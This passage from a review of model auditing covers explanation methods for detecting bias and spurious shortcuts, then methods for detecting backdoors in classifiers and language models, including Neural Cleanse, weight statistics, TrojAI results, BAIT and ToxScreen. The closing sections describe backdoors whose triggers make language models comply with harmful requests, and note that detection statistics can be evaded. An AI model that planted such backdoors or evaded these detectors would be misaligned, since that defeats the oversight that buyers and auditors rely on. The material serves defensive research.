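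Hansen and Loftus also simulated 2,000 job seekers, of whom 63% of one gender and 23% of the other applied for a job. The hiring data therefore left out most of one group. Outcome tests are vulnerable to the same problem. If an employer interviewed half the applicants of each gender, the ratio of interview rates would be 1, but only 11.5% of job seekers in one group would get an interview, against 31.5% in the other. Hansen and Loftus left SHAP and LIME for future work, but these methods also use only the inputs and data that the auditor supplies.

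Popoola and Sheppard go further, calling post-hoc methods "structurally incapable" of certifying that a model's decision process is fair. They argue that certification requires assumptions about cause and effect that observed data cannot confirm. To say how a model would have treated someone of a different ethnicity, an examiner has to decide whether that person would also have had a different income or postcode. This is a strong objection to certifying a model as fair, but it does not undermine the narrower finding that a model changed its decision when an examiner changed only the ethnicity entry.

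### Explanations that fit some groups worse

An explanation method can work better for some groups than for others. Balagopalan, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias*, tested this on data about income, law students, intensive-care patients and criminal defendants. For each dataset they trained a logistic regression and a neural network. They explained both with methods including LIME, which builds a simple model of each case, and measured how often that simple model gave the same answer as the original model.

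For the neural network trained on law student data, the racial group with the lowest agreement was 21.4 percentage points below the average for all students. For the logistic regression trained on the same data, the gap was 2 points. Average agreement exceeded 85% for every model, so a developer who checked only the average could have missed the gap. Balagopalan and colleagues report that a concurrent study, *Fairness via Explanation Quality* (2022), also found differences between groups.

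The worst-served group can be the majority. For the neural network trained on income data, agreement was 20.6 points lower for one sex than for the other but only 6.9 points below the average, so the sex with lower agreement must have made up about two-thirds of the people.

SHAP had no such gaps when it used all the inputs, because its values always add up to the model's output. But people often want short explanations, and gaps appeared when Balagopalan and colleagues limited the number of inputs SHAP could use.

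Unequal fit matters for detecting discrimination because an examiner may judge the original model by its simpler imitation. Balagopalan and colleagues prove that

gap in the imitation − gap in the model = average error for X − average error for Y

where each gap is X's approval rate minus Y's, and an error is the imitation's output minus the model's. Suppose a model approves 50% of X and 70% of Y. The imitation is wrong about 10% of each group, but it wrongly approves people from X and wrongly refuses people from Y. It therefore approves 60% of both groups, and a gap of 20 percentage points disappears. The imitation is 90% accurate for each group, so comparing its accuracy between groups would not reveal the problem. The examiner has to check the direction of the errors, or simply compare the original model's decisions.

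Balagopalan and colleagues tried to correct the differences in fit. For neural networks, giving extra weight to cases that LIME had first got wrong narrowed the gaps on three of the four datasets but did not remove them. Training on equal numbers from each group did not reliably narrow the gaps for simple decision trees that imitated the whole model. Gaps shrank when the inputs contained less information about group membership. On the intensive-care data, using ten inputs that revealed little about patients' sex reduced the gaps in agreement to 0.6 points or less.

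### A health-care algorithm that predicted the wrong thing

A comparison of outcomes revealed one of the best-known cases of algorithmic bias. US health systems used a commercial algorithm to choose patients for programmes that offer extra care to people with complex needs. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, found that Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients to whom the algorithm gave the same risk score.

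The study covered 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital. The hospital automatically identified patients for the programme if their scores were above the 97th percentile. At that score, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and white patients 3.8. Black patients also had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure and anaemia. If Black and white patients with the same score had been equally ill, Black patients' share of those automatically identified would have risen from 17.7% to 46.5%.

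The algorithm did not use race as an input. It also passed a reasonable outcome test, because Black and white patients with the same score went on to have similar medical costs. At the median score, costs averaged $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for white patients. The bias appeared only when Obermeyer and colleagues compared scores with health instead of costs.

They could also find the cause, because they knew the developers had trained the algorithm to predict total medical spending. Black patients cost an average of $1,801 less per year than white patients with the same number of chronic conditions, partly because they had less access to care. An algorithm that predicted spending accurately would therefore underestimate Black patients' needs.

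To test this explanation, Obermeyer and colleagues trained new models on the same kind of inputs with different targets. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-scoring group when the target was total cost and 26.7% when it was the number of active chronic conditions. The health-based model was worse at finding expensive patients, as its highest-scoring group accounted for 12.1% of all costs, compared with 16.5% for the cost-based model.

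In this case, the explanation came from knowing the training target and from an experiment that changed it. SHAP would probably have attributed high scores to past diagnoses and medical spending. Those attributions could have been faithful to the model and would have looked medically sensible, but no single input was at fault. Neither SHAP nor query access would have revealed the training target.

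Human review did little to correct the bias. Doctors decided whether to enrol many of the patients, and 19.2% of those enrolled were Black. Choosing at random among patients with similar scores would have produced 18.3%, a difference that is not statistically significant. Choosing the patients with the worst predicted health at each score level would have produced 26.9%.

According to Chicago Booth's *How Some Experiments Use Emails to Control for Systemic Bias*, the manufacturer confirmed the bias on data from more than 3.5 million patients. It then worked with the researchers on a target that combined costs with health, which reduced the bias by 86% on one measure. In later research, *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* reports a data-based measure that could identify the fairest of the available targets from a sample of 1,024 patients.

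Researchers call this problem label bias, meaning that the recorded outcome differs systematically from the one that matters. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* (Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel, 2024) shows that label bias can make additional inputs harmful. Suppose two people have the same number of past arrests, but one lives in a heavily policed neighbourhood. If the neighbourhood has little effect on behaviour, that person has probably committed fewer crimes, since police there catch a larger share of offenders. A model trained to predict arrests will still give that person the higher risk if it uses neighbourhood as an input.

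Attributions and error-rate tests might not expose this mistake. The attribution would correctly show that the neighbourhood raised the score, and the test would measure errors against the same arrest records. An examiner needs a better measure of the outcome, as Obermeyer and colleagues had for health, or defensible assumptions about how the records came to be wrong.

### Tracing a gap to its inputs

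Attributions are most useful once an outcome test has found a gap and the examiner wants to know where it comes from. Because SHAP values add up, they can divide a gap between groups as well as a single score. If the examiner uses the same comparison group for everyone, its average cancels out when comparing X with Y:

average output for X − average output for Y = Σ (average φᵢ for X − average φᵢ for Y)

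Here φᵢ is the SHAP value of input i, and the sum runs over all the inputs. Papanikou and colleagues describe earlier work by Begley and colleagues that used this property to measure unfairness. For example, suppose a model gives members of X an average default risk of 0.24 and members of Y an average of 0.14. The difference of 0.10 might divide as follows:

| Input | Average SHAP value for X | Average SHAP value for Y | Contribution to the gap |
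|---|---|---|---|
| Postcode | +0.030 | −0.030 | 0.06 |
| Income | +0.015 | −0.015 | 0.03 |
| Missed payments | +0.005 | −0.005 | 0.01 |
| Total | +0.050 | −0.050 | 0.10 |

When a model has hundreds of inputs, a table like this can save an examiner a lot of work. The examiner can now check whether postcode predicts default among people with similar incomes and payment records, and ask the lender to retrain the model without postcode. Outcome tests cannot identify which inputs to check. A misleading attribution does limited harm here, because the examiner can see whether the gap has narrowed in the retrained model.

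The division is most reliable for an additive model, where the choice of comparison group does not affect the result. If inputs interact, a different comparison group can change their shares. The table explains a gap in average risk, which may differ greatly from the gap in approval rates. If many members of X have risks just above the lender's limit, a small difference in average risk can cause a large difference in approval rates.

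Removing the input behind a gap may not be the best remedy. In the FinRegLab study, automated searches produced fairer credit models than removing the inputs that contributed most to the gap. Identifying the input also doesn't settle who should act. *From Explaining to Diagnosing* distinguishes bias that a system produces, which developers can correct, from inequality in society that the system reflects. If postcode doesn't help predict default, the lender can drop it. If members of X earn less because employers discriminate against them, the 0.03 from income may accurately reflect their risk of default, and changing the lender's model would not raise their pay.

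## Can explanations reveal a fault that nobody suspected?

Examiners know what to look for when they test a model for discrimination, but not when the fault is one they don't suspect, such as reliance on a spurious signal. A spurious signal is a feature that predicts the label in the training data but has no real connection to the task. A model that relies on one can still pass its tests, because the test examples held back from training usually contain the same signal.

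In *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, Delzer and Bender (2026) trained a network to find breast cancer in microscope images from two hospitals, whose images differed in colour. In one version of the data, 98% of the healthy tissue came from one hospital and 98% of the cancerous tissue from the other. The network classified 99% of the held-back images correctly. When each hospital supplied equal numbers of healthy and cancerous images, it classified only 55% correctly, barely better than chance.

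Researchers call this the Clever Hans effect. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) describes Hans as a horse that seemed to understand human language but was responding to the questioner's facial expressions.

An examiner can confirm that the cancer network relies on colour by recolouring some images and checking whether the outputs change. Discovering this reliance in the first place is harder, because the examiner has to notice something odd in the explanations without knowing that colour matters.

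### Snow, author names and source tags

In the best-known success, explanations exposed a classifier that told wolves from huskies by the snow. Ribeiro and colleagues had deliberately given it this flaw by training it on 20 photographs in which every wolf and no husky had snow behind it. They showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students who had taken a machine learning course. Before seeing any explanations, ten students trusted the model and 12 mentioned the snow or background as a possible cue. After seeing explanations of the same predictions, three trusted it and 25 mentioned the snow.

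The explanations clearly helped, but almost half the students had thought of snow without them. The ten photographs also included a husky on snow and a wolf without snow, both of which the model got wrong. An examiner looking for an unknown fault can't count on having such revealing examples.

A second experiment by Ribeiro and colleagues comes closer to revealing an unsuspected fault. They trained a classifier to tell online posts about Christianity from posts about atheism, and it learned to use author names and other header text. It was 94.0% accurate on held-back posts but only 57.3% accurate on web pages about the same subjects. Paid participants with no expertise in machine learning read explanations of its predictions and marked words the classifier should not use. Classifiers retrained without those words did better on the web pages, which the participants had never seen. The participants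 knew to look for such words, but nobody told them which ones. They could succeed because an author's name is easy to read and obviously irrelevant to a post's subject.

Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, found a fault that nobody had planted in an image classifier trained on PASCAL VOC, a widely used collection of 9,963 photographs. The classifier's heat maps for horses were brightest in the lower left corner, where about a fifth of the horse pictures had a tag naming their source. Experiments confirmed that the classifier relied on the tag. Cutting it out greatly weakened the prediction of "horse", and pasting it onto a picture of a Ferrari changed the prediction from "car" to "horse".

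The tag was common enough to find by looking at individual heat maps. If a signal appears in a share p of the images, the chance that a random sample of n images contains it at least once is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

About one in five of the horse pictures has a tag, so ten chosen at random would include at least one tag 89% of the time. If a signal appeared in only one image in a thousand, an examiner would need about 3,000 heat maps for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, and would then have to recognise it as a fault.

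### Sorting heat maps into groups

Nobody can study thousands of heat maps carefully. Lapuschkin and colleagues therefore developed spectral relevance analysis, or SpRAy, which sorts them automatically:

1. Compute a heat map for every image of a class, such as "horse".
2. Measure how similar each heat map is to the others.
3. Use these similarities to sort the heat maps into clusters.
4. Have a person look at each cluster and decide whether the model is using a sensible strategy.

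For horses, SpRAy found four clusters. In one, the classifier relied on the horse and rider, and in another, on hurdles and other riding equipment. In the remaining two, one of upright pictures and one of wide pictures, it relied on source tags.

SpRAy also exposed a fault in a second model, a neural network. Lapuschkin and colleagues had already inspected its heat maps by hand for all 20 classes without noticing anything wrong. SpRAy's clusters showed that the network recognised some aeroplanes by the edges of the image. The network accepted only square images, so the software padded the others, and for aeroplanes the padding was mostly plain blue. Changing the padding strongly affected the network's output. This is good evidence that explanations can reveal an unsuspected fault, since the same researchers had missed it before.

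Delzer and Bender found SpRAy less dependable. They tested it on nine versions of five image datasets and could not get usable clusters for four of the nine. The failures included both versions of a task in which the network had to recognise blond hair and the spurious signal was the person's sex. Sex shows in many parts of a face, so the heat maps did not fall into clear groups. SpRAy needed extensive tuning for some of the others, and Delzer and Bender doubt that someone who didn't already know the fault could have found the right settings.

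The test was hard because, in most versions, only eight of the 800 training images in a group went against the spurious pattern, for example by showing cancerous tissue from the hospital that supplied mostly healthy samples. But someone examining a real model doesn't know how hard the problem is, so finding no suspicious clusters is weak evidence that the model is sound.

### Models with planted signals

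Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, directly tested the difference between confirming a fault and discovering one. They imagined an engineer who receives a finished model for detecting arthritis in knee X-rays and doesn't know that it relies on a hospital tag in the images.

Researchers trained networks to estimate bone age from hand X-rays, grade arthritis from knee X-rays and identify dog breeds from photographs. In some training sets, they added a spurious signal (a hospital tag, a stripe or a blurred background) to every image of one class. To check that a network had learned the signal, they added it to images that the network had placed in other classes. They counted the network as faulty if more than 85% of these images moved to the class with the signal, and as sound if fewer than 10% did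 so whichever signal was added.

They tested four kinds of heat map. Three were plain gradients, integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, which averages the gradients of many slightly noisy copies of an image. The fourth was guided backpropagation. Three measures compare the maps on a scale where 1 means identical:

- **Known-signal detection** compares the faulty model's map of a tagged image with an ideal map that highlights only the tag. A high score is good.
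- **Cause for concern** compares the faulty model's map of an untagged image with a sound model's map of the same image. A high score is bad, because the faulty model then looks normal.
- **False alarm** compares the two models' maps of a tagged image. A high score is bad, because the sound model then looks faulty.

The results for the hospital tag were:

| Images and method | Known-signal detection | Cause for concern | False alarm |
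|---|---|---|---|
| Hand X-rays, three gradient methods | 0.65–0.67 | 0.35–0.39 | 0.51–0.55 |
| Hand X-rays, guided backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.75 | 0.68 |
| Knee X-rays, three gradient methods | 0.47–0.51 | 0.32–0.35 | 0.45–0.47 |
| Knee X-rays, guided backpropagation | 0.76 | 0.66 | 0.69 |
| Dogs, three gradient methods | 0.71–0.79 | 0.39–0.42 | 0.59–0.68 |
| Dogs, guided backpropagation | 0.88 | 0.64 | 0.73 |

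The maps usually highlighted the tag when the image contained it. They did much worse with the blurred background, where known-signal detection was between 0.13 and 0.35. A blur has no outline for a heat map to highlight, so even an examiner who suspected the blur would struggle to confirm it from the maps.

A bright tag on a heat map does not prove that the model uses the tag. For dogs, the sound model's plain gradient maps scored 0.76 for similarity to the ideal tag-only map, while the faulty model's scored 0.71. An examiner who relied on the maps alone could have judged the wrong model faulty. Removing the tag and checking whether the prediction changes, as Lapuschkin and colleagues did with the horses, would avoid this mistake and requires only query access.

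*Benchmarking Time-localized Explanations for Audio Classification Models* (2025) had a similar problem. A model learned to recognise an emotion in sound recordings partly by coughs that the researchers had added to its training data. The explanations located the coughs with a score of 0.92, where 1 is perfect. The study concludes that the explanations would have exposed the fault to someone who did not know about it. However, the explanations were for recordings that contained added coughs, and a model trained on clean data also gave the cough some importance.

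Adebayo and colleagues found that concept tests (TCAV) detected the tag and the stripe when the examiner tested for them, but did poorly on the blur. When the examiner tested only ordinary concepts, such as parts of the hand, the results for faulty and sound models did not differ significantly. Another method automatically divides images into segments and uses those as the concepts, so the examiner doesn't have to suspect the tag beforehand. It isolated the tag in only 25% of the examples tested and was ineffective for the stripe and the blur.

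The third type of explanation ranks training images by their influence on a prediction. When the examiner explained the prediction for a tagged image, the faulty model's most influential training images tended to have tags too, but the examiner had to choose a tagged image first. A common measure of the quality of these rankings, the share of influential images that belong to the correct class, improved when the model was faulty.

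### The missing reference model

Adebayo and colleagues conclude from the cause-for-concern scores that heat maps do not reveal an unknown tag, but the scores support a narrower conclusion. The study's scale defines 0.2 to 0.4 as weak visual similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and above 0.75 as high. Seven of the nine scores for the three gradient methods were below 0.4, and the other two were 0.41 and 0.42. With these methods, the faulty and sound models therefore produced noticeably different maps of the same untagged images. Only guided backpropagation produced maps that looked much alike.

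The engineer in the example would still not notice, because there is only one model to inspect. Its map of an untagged knee would highlight some areas more than others, but the engineer couldn't tell from the map that a sound model would have highlighted different ones. To see the difference, the engineer would need a clean reference model, meaning one of the same kind that is known to be free of the fault. An operator that had such a model could use it instead of the faulty one.

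Even one reference model might not be enough. Retraining alone can change a model's explanations, and Adebayo and colleagues do not report how similar the maps of two sound models were. If two sound models also scored about 0.35, the same score between a sound and a suspect model would not be evidence of a fault. An examiner would need several reference models to find out how much variation is normal.

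### Differences that people cannot see

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, replied that explanations contain more evidence of unknown faults than these similarity scores suggest. Their method replaces the human examiner with a second machine learning model, which classifies each explanation as coming from a faulty model or not. The score is the share of explanations classified correctly, so 0.5 is no better than chance.

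Cardozo and colleagues used three spurious signals: a small square, a stripe and random noise over the whole image. For each signal, they trained 100 faulty and 100 sound models on simple pictures of shapes. They then trained the detector on explanations from 70 models of each kind and tested it on explanations from the remaining 60 models.

On pictures of three-dimensional shapes, the detector scored between 0.99 and 1.00 using heat maps from integrated gradients. It did almost as well on pictures that contained no signal and belonged to a class that had never contained one, although a person would see nothing unusual in these maps. On simpler flat shapes, it scored between 0.72 and 0.83 overall. Across both datasets, it scored between 0.68 and 0.89 using rankings of influential training images, and between 0.57 and 0.74 using a method that extracts concepts from the network.

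In the same experiments, visual similarity was a poor indicator of whether a fault could be detected. For the three-dimensional shapes, the heat maps had cause-for-concern scores between 0.81 and 0.85, which counts as high similarity, yet the detector could separate the faulty models from the sound ones almost perfectly.

This is a strong reply to the claim that the explanations contain no evidence of the fault, but it does not solve the engineer's problem. The detector learned from 70 models with the same signal it later had to find, so the experiment doesn't show that a detector trained on stripes would recognise a model that relied on a hospital tag. Someone who can build dozens of faulty models to train a detector has already thought of the fault. The approach makes more sense for a regulator or large developer that wants to screen many similar models for a list of common faults.

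### Finding suspects to test

An examiner who doesn't suspect a particular fault can also list many possible faults and test each one. *UNMASK* (2026) does this for text classifiers, starting with a list of candidate cues and first checking each on training examples where the cue points to the wrong label. Suppose the word "festival" appears mostly in favourable film reviews. A model that has learned to rely on the word should misclassify unfavourable reviews as favourable more often when they contain it. If it misclassifies 30% of them, compared with 10% in a control group without the word, a statistical test can show whether the difference is likely to be chance.

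Reviews that mention festivals may differ from other reviews in several ways, so this check cannot prove that the word itself is responsible. It discards weak candidates before a more demanding stage that tests altered texts. The method can still find only faults on its list of candidates.

Counterfactual images don't require such a list. Suppose a network decides whether people are smiling, and software makes the smallest realistic change to a photograph of an unsmiling person that reverses the network's decision. If the change adds a smile, the network may be using the right feature. If the change leaves the mouth as it was but darkens a watermark in the corner, the network has been using the watermark. A person can spot the problem by judging whether the face is smiling, even if they never suspected the watermark.

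Delzer and Bender tested a correction method based on this idea. It collects the counterfactuals that the network misclassified but the judge did not, labels them correctly and trains the network on them. In one version of the smiling task, average accuracy across the four combinations of smile and watermark rose from 51.3% to 79.6%. The method achieved the best average on six of the nine dataset versions, but brought no improvement on one version of the cancer task.

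However, these experiments used another network as the judge instead of a person. That network was trained on data without the spurious pattern, so it was effectively a clean reference model. A person can easily replace it for judging smiles, but only an expert could do so for cancer, and for credit there may be no suitable judge, because nobody can tell from an altered loan application whether the borrower would now repay.

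### Whether people notice

Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people to judge dog-breed classifiers with the help of explanations. About half had trained a machine learning model before. Some participants were told about possible spurious signals and others were not. They rated how likely they were to recommend each model for use, from 1 for "definitely not" to 5 for "definitely". The median ratings were:

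| What participants saw | Sound model, not told | Faulty model, not told | Sound model, told | Faulty model, told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad heat maps | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Concept tests | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Participants who had not been told what to look for did not conclusively reject the faulty models with any explanation method. Among those who had been told, only the group using concept tests did. In the group that had not been told, the median rating of the faulty models still fell from 4 with predictions alone to a neutral 3 with each kind of explanation. With heat maps and concept tests, the sound models kept their rating of 4, so these participants became more suspicious of the faulty models specifically. Influential training images lowered both ratings equally, so they did not help people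 tell the models apart. A neutral rating would not keep a faulty model out of use, though it might prompt someone to investigate.

People may also follow a faulty model even when its explanation plainly shows the fault. University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes a trial led by Sarah Jabbour, published in 2023, in which 457 hospital clinicians diagnosed patients who had acute respiratory failure. Some of the AI models they consulted were deliberately biased. One gave a high probability of pneumonia to anyone aged 80 or over, and its heat maps highlighted signs of age, such as low bone density, instead of the lungs.

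Without AI, the clinicians' diagnoses were 73.0% accurate. The biased models lowered this by 11.3 percentage points without explanations and by 9.1 points with heat maps. The heat maps helped by an estimated 2.3 points, but the 95% confidence interval ran from a loss of 2.7 points to a gain of 7.2. This is consistent with a modest benefit, but not with one large enough to undo the harm. The trial measured diagnoses, so some clinicians may have noticed the odd heat maps and followed the model anyway.

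Later research on clinicians gives little reason to expect more from heat maps. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, describes a study of 35 neurosurgeons reading brain scans. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% with AI predictions. It was 88.5% when they also saw heat maps, but this further gain was not statistically significant. In *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, explanations did not significantly change clinicians' trust in a model or their reliance on it. Their confidence rose, possibly because they were doing the task for the third time.

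More information can make a fault harder to notice. In *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models*, Correll, Havens and Nourani (2026) built a model that predicted that every Black man would fail the US bar exam and everyone else would pass. It was 93.7% accurate, but predicting that everyone would pass would have been 94.8% accurate. Each of 83 participants saw eight candidates with the model's predictions and judged whether each would pass.

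One group saw little more than the candidate's profile and the prediction. Another also saw accuracy statistics, charts of the candidate's grades and the results of similar candidates. All of this information was true, but none of it showed how the model worked. Participants who saw everything agreed with the model 82.6% of the time, compared with 69.5% for the others, and trusted it more than the group that saw least. In the group that saw least, 12 of 28 mentioned a possible problem with race or gender, a larger share than in either of the groups that saw more. No participant fully worked out what the model was doing.

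Correll and colleagues deliberately left out the scores showing which inputs mattered. Those scores would have pointed to race and gender, the only two inputs the model used.

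## Can a poisoned model be recognised after training?

A spurious signal usually gets into a model by accident, whereas an attacker installs a backdoor on purpose and tries to hide it. The lending model with a backdoor approves anyone who asks for exactly 7,313 euros. An auditor could test it on thousands of past loans and find nothing wrong, unless one of those borrowers had asked for that amount.

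### Explaining a triggered decision

If an examiner already has an input that contains the trigger, attribution can help identify it. Suppose the loan amount affects the model's output only through the trigger, and the comparison group has an average risk of 0.20. An applicant whose other details would give a risk of 0.60 asks for 7,313 euros, and the model returns 0.05. Revealing the amount first lowers the risk by 0.15 from the group average, and revealing it last lowers the risk by 0.55, so its SHAP value is the average of the two changes, −0.35. The other details together get +0.20. An examiner who sees the loan amount outweigh a bad credit record has good reason to resubmit the application with 7,312 euros. The model then returns a risk of 0.60 and the application is refused, which exposes the backdoor.

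If the same applicant had asked for 7,300 euros, the amount would have a SHAP value of zero, as long as nobody in the comparison group asked for 7,313 euros. An examiner could collect thousands of faithful explanations like this one without getting any closer to finding the trigger.

The same is true inside language models. Reese and colleagues examined 40 models from TrojAI, the IARPA research programme on backdoors. They trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers of a model's internal activity, to tell prompts that set off a backdoor from prompts that did not. For the median backdoor, the best probe ranked a random triggered prompt above a random untriggered one 99.3% of the time. The signal usually appeared by the fourth of 32 layers. But the researchers needed triggered prompts to train the probes, so they had to know the trigger already.

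Attributions for ordinary inputs may still contain traces that a machine can detect, as Cardozo and colleagues found for planted signals. In a TrojAI round on software that detects malicious PDF files, one team trained a classifier on attributions from clean and poisoned models. At best, it rated a random poisoned model as more likely to be poisoned than a random clean one 99% of the time. The team needed many models of both kinds to train it. Reese and colleagues also doubt that the approach would work for tasks such as locating objects in images, where triggers do not stand out clearly in attributions.

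### Searching for the trigger

Trigger inversion works backwards from the model to a pattern that would set off a backdoor. The best-known version is Neural Cleanse, which Wang, Yao and colleagues published in 2019 for image classifiers. It needs some clean images and access to the model's gradients:

1. Pick a class, such as "80 km/h speed limit", and suppose that it is the attacker's target.
2. Search for one pattern that makes the model put clean images of every other class into the target class.
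3. Shrink the pattern as far as possible while it still works.
4. Repeat the search for every class.
5. Compare the sizes of the patterns, and suspect any class with an unusually small one.

The search applies the same change to every image x:

x′ = (1 − m) × x + m × p

Here p is the pattern, and m is a mask with a value between 0 and 1 for each pixel. Where m is 0 the original pixel stays, and where m is 1 the pattern replaces it. The search looks for the m and p that minimise

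average loss(f(x′), t) + λ × Σ m

The loss is small when the model assigns the altered images to the target class t. The second term adds up the mask, so it penalises large patterns, and λ sets how strongly. The method resembles the search for a counterfactual explanation, except that a single change has to work for all the images.

Making a clean model classify every kind of road sign as a speed limit usually requires changing much of the picture. If the model has a backdoor, changing a patch the size of a small sticker may be enough. Suppose a model has ten classes, and the smallest masks that make it assign other images to each class cover 48, 50, 52, 55, 57, 60, 62, 65, 68 and 9 pixels. The median is 56, and the median distance from it is 6. Neural Cleanse divides each mask's distance from the median by 1.4826 times the median distance, here about 8.9, which makes the result comparable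 to a number of standard deviations. The 9-pixel mask scores 47 / 8.9, or about 5.3. Neural Cleanse flags small masks that score above 2, so it reports a backdoor in that class.

An examiner can also test the result of trigger inversion by pasting the recovered pattern onto new images and counting how often the model's answer changes. But the pattern may look nothing like the attacker's trigger. Reese and colleagues describe a competition in which 100 people saw recovered triggers and chose what each one showed from eight options, so guessing would be right 12.5% of the time. With a method that used image-generating software to make the patterns more recognisable, 92% identified a clownfish and 82% a smiley face, but only 17% identified a strawberry and 5% an elephant-skin texture.

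The method relies on the trigger being small and always the same. It can miss a trigger that covers the whole image, such as a colour filter, or several triggers that lead to the same class. If the attacker gives every class a backdoor, no class stands out. The search is also slow, because it starts again for each class. Yu, Yin and colleagues (2026) report in *Fast and Lightweight Backdoor Detection via Head Random Probing* that Neural Cleanse needs more than eight days for a model with 250 classes.

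### Looking for traces in the weights

Training a backdoor into a model changes its weights, and an examiner can look for those changes without running the model. According to one team in TrojAI, the last layer of an image classifier is a good place to look, because a poisoned model must assign to the target class both that class's own images and any image that carries the trigger. The target class therefore responds to a much wider range of internal activity than the other classes do. In many common designs, this leaves an unusually large sum of positive weights in the target class's part of the last layer.

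Other teams recorded each layer's smallest, largest and average weights, along with structural measures such as the singular values of its weight matrix. They used these statistics from models already labelled clean or poisoned to train an ordinary classifier, which can then check a new model quickly.

Comparing models weight by weight is harder, because the order of the units in a layer is arbitrary. Swapping two units along with all their connections rearranges the model's weights but leaves its outputs unchanged. The weights of two clean models may therefore look completely different if the models started training from different random weights. In one study of small networks that recognise handwritten digits, sorting the weights in each layer by value before comparing them raised the share of pairs the detector ranked correctly from 54% to 87%.

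Weight analysis gives a suspicion score but doesn't identify the trigger, so the examiner can't demonstrate the backdoor to anyone else. It also becomes less reliable as models grow, because a large model has more weights than its main task requires and an attacker can spread a backdoor thinly across many of them. An attacker who knows which statistics the examiner uses can also adjust the weights so that those statistics look normal.

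Yu and colleagues' detector, HTell, combines the two ideas. It feeds random noise directly into the last part of an image classifier and counts how often the classifier predicts each class. A backdoor tends to enlarge the region belonging to its target class, so the classifier assigns much of the noise to that class. HTell needs no images, gradients or search, and takes about 13 milliseconds per model. On a benchmark of more than 6,000 poisoned and 700 clean models, it caught 99.03% of the poisoned ones and wrongly flagged 2.11% of the clean ones.

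Under standard cryptographic assumptions, attackers can build some backdoors that are provably undetectable by any efficient test.

### Hidden test models in TrojAI

IARPA set up TrojAI because organisations often buy or download models without seeing how they were trained. NIST trained 19,264 models for it, about half of them with backdoors. The models ranged from networks with a few small layers to language models with up to 9 billion parameters. Research teams received some labelled examples and submitted their detectors as software packages, which NIST ran on models the teams had never seen. The teams therefore couldn't inspect those models by hand or adapt a detector to a known trigger.

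The table shows the best results Reese and colleagues report for selected rounds. Each figure is the probability that the detector ranks a random poisoned model as more suspicious than a random clean one, so guessing gives 0.50.

| Models tested | Weight analysis | Trigger inversion |
|---|---|---|
| Image classifiers, four rounds, 2020–21 | – | 0.91–0.93 |
| Object detectors, August 2022 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
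| Image classifiers, September 2022 | 0.99 | 0.86 |
| Object detectors, February 2023 | 0.75 | 0.93 |
| Simulated agents, July 2023 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Malware detectors for Android apps, November 2023 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Malware detectors for network traffic, February 2024 | 0.72 | 0.71 |
| Language models, April 2024 | – | 1.00 |

Both approaches work on many kinds of models, but a good result in one round did little to predict the result in the next. One version of weight analysis scored 0.96 in the first round on object detectors and 0.52 in the second, six months later. Reese and colleagues conclude that techniques developed for images often fail on language, and that moving to a new domain took the teams a lot of work. Even within a domain, many poisoning detectors were extremely sensitive to details such as the learning rate used in training and the type of trigger, which a buyer checking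 a downloaded model usually doesn't know.

The models in the official tests also had triggers that worked reliably. An attacker who can try a trigger many times may accept one that works less often. Researchers ran the four detectors that had scored 1.00 in the April 2024 round on 12 language models with less reliable triggers. Some did much worse, and the worst result was close to guessing. In an earlier round on models that answer questions, the median drop in score was less than 0.05, so weaker backdoors are not always harder to find.

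### Clean models that look poisoned

False alarms were a persistent problem in TrojAI. Trigger inversion looks for a small pattern that reliably changes a model's output, but a clean model that has learned a shortcut may also have such a pattern. Outsiders can craft patterns that fool clean models too. NIST tried to reduce false alarms by making its models accurate and resistant to crafted inputs, but the teams still had to filter out many.

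Some natural weaknesses would be hard to guess. One clean image classifier's accuracy on military facilities differed significantly for pictures taken between 8 and 9 in the morning. An attacker who discovered this could exploit it much like a planted trigger.

The operator should deal with a weakness whatever its origin, but evidence of sabotage could include planted examples in the training data or a trigger too specific to have arisen by chance. For example, a rule that approves anyone who asks for 7,313 euros would be hard to explain as an accident if the training data contained no unusual loans of that size.

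### Language models

Reese and colleagues call large language models an unsolved security challenge that makes "traditional detection methods obsolete and computationally infeasible". The perfect scores in the April 2024 round seem to conflict with this, but that round had only 12 test models, whose triggers were fixed phrases that produced a fixed response more than 95% of the time.

The winning method, BAIT, searches for the attacker's fixed response rather than the trigger. It tries each token in the vocabulary as the first token of that response and checks how strongly the model predicts the next ones. This works because a model trained to produce a particular sentence after a trigger tends to complete that sentence once it has the first token, even without the trigger. In a separate test on 125 language models, BAIT ranked a poisoned model above a clean one 98% of the time, compared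 with an average of 61% for methods that search for trigger and response together. But a backdoor need not produce a particular sentence. It could make a model stop refusing harmful requests, for example, or its trigger could be a topic.

In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) tested backdoors of this more open-ended kind. They trained about 800 poisoned versions of six language models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters. The backdoors made models comply with harmful requests, label such requests as safe, answer in a hostile tone or disparage a particular person. Many of the triggers were short, such as the word "pls". The examiner could read the weights and knew which behaviour to look for, but did not know the trigger and had no training data or clean reference model.

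Gradient-based search never recovered a planted trigger. It adjusts a string of tokens step by step to make the unwanted behaviour more likely, much as Neural Cleanse adjusts pixels. It kept finding jailbreaks instead, which are strings that make a model misbehave without using the backdoor.

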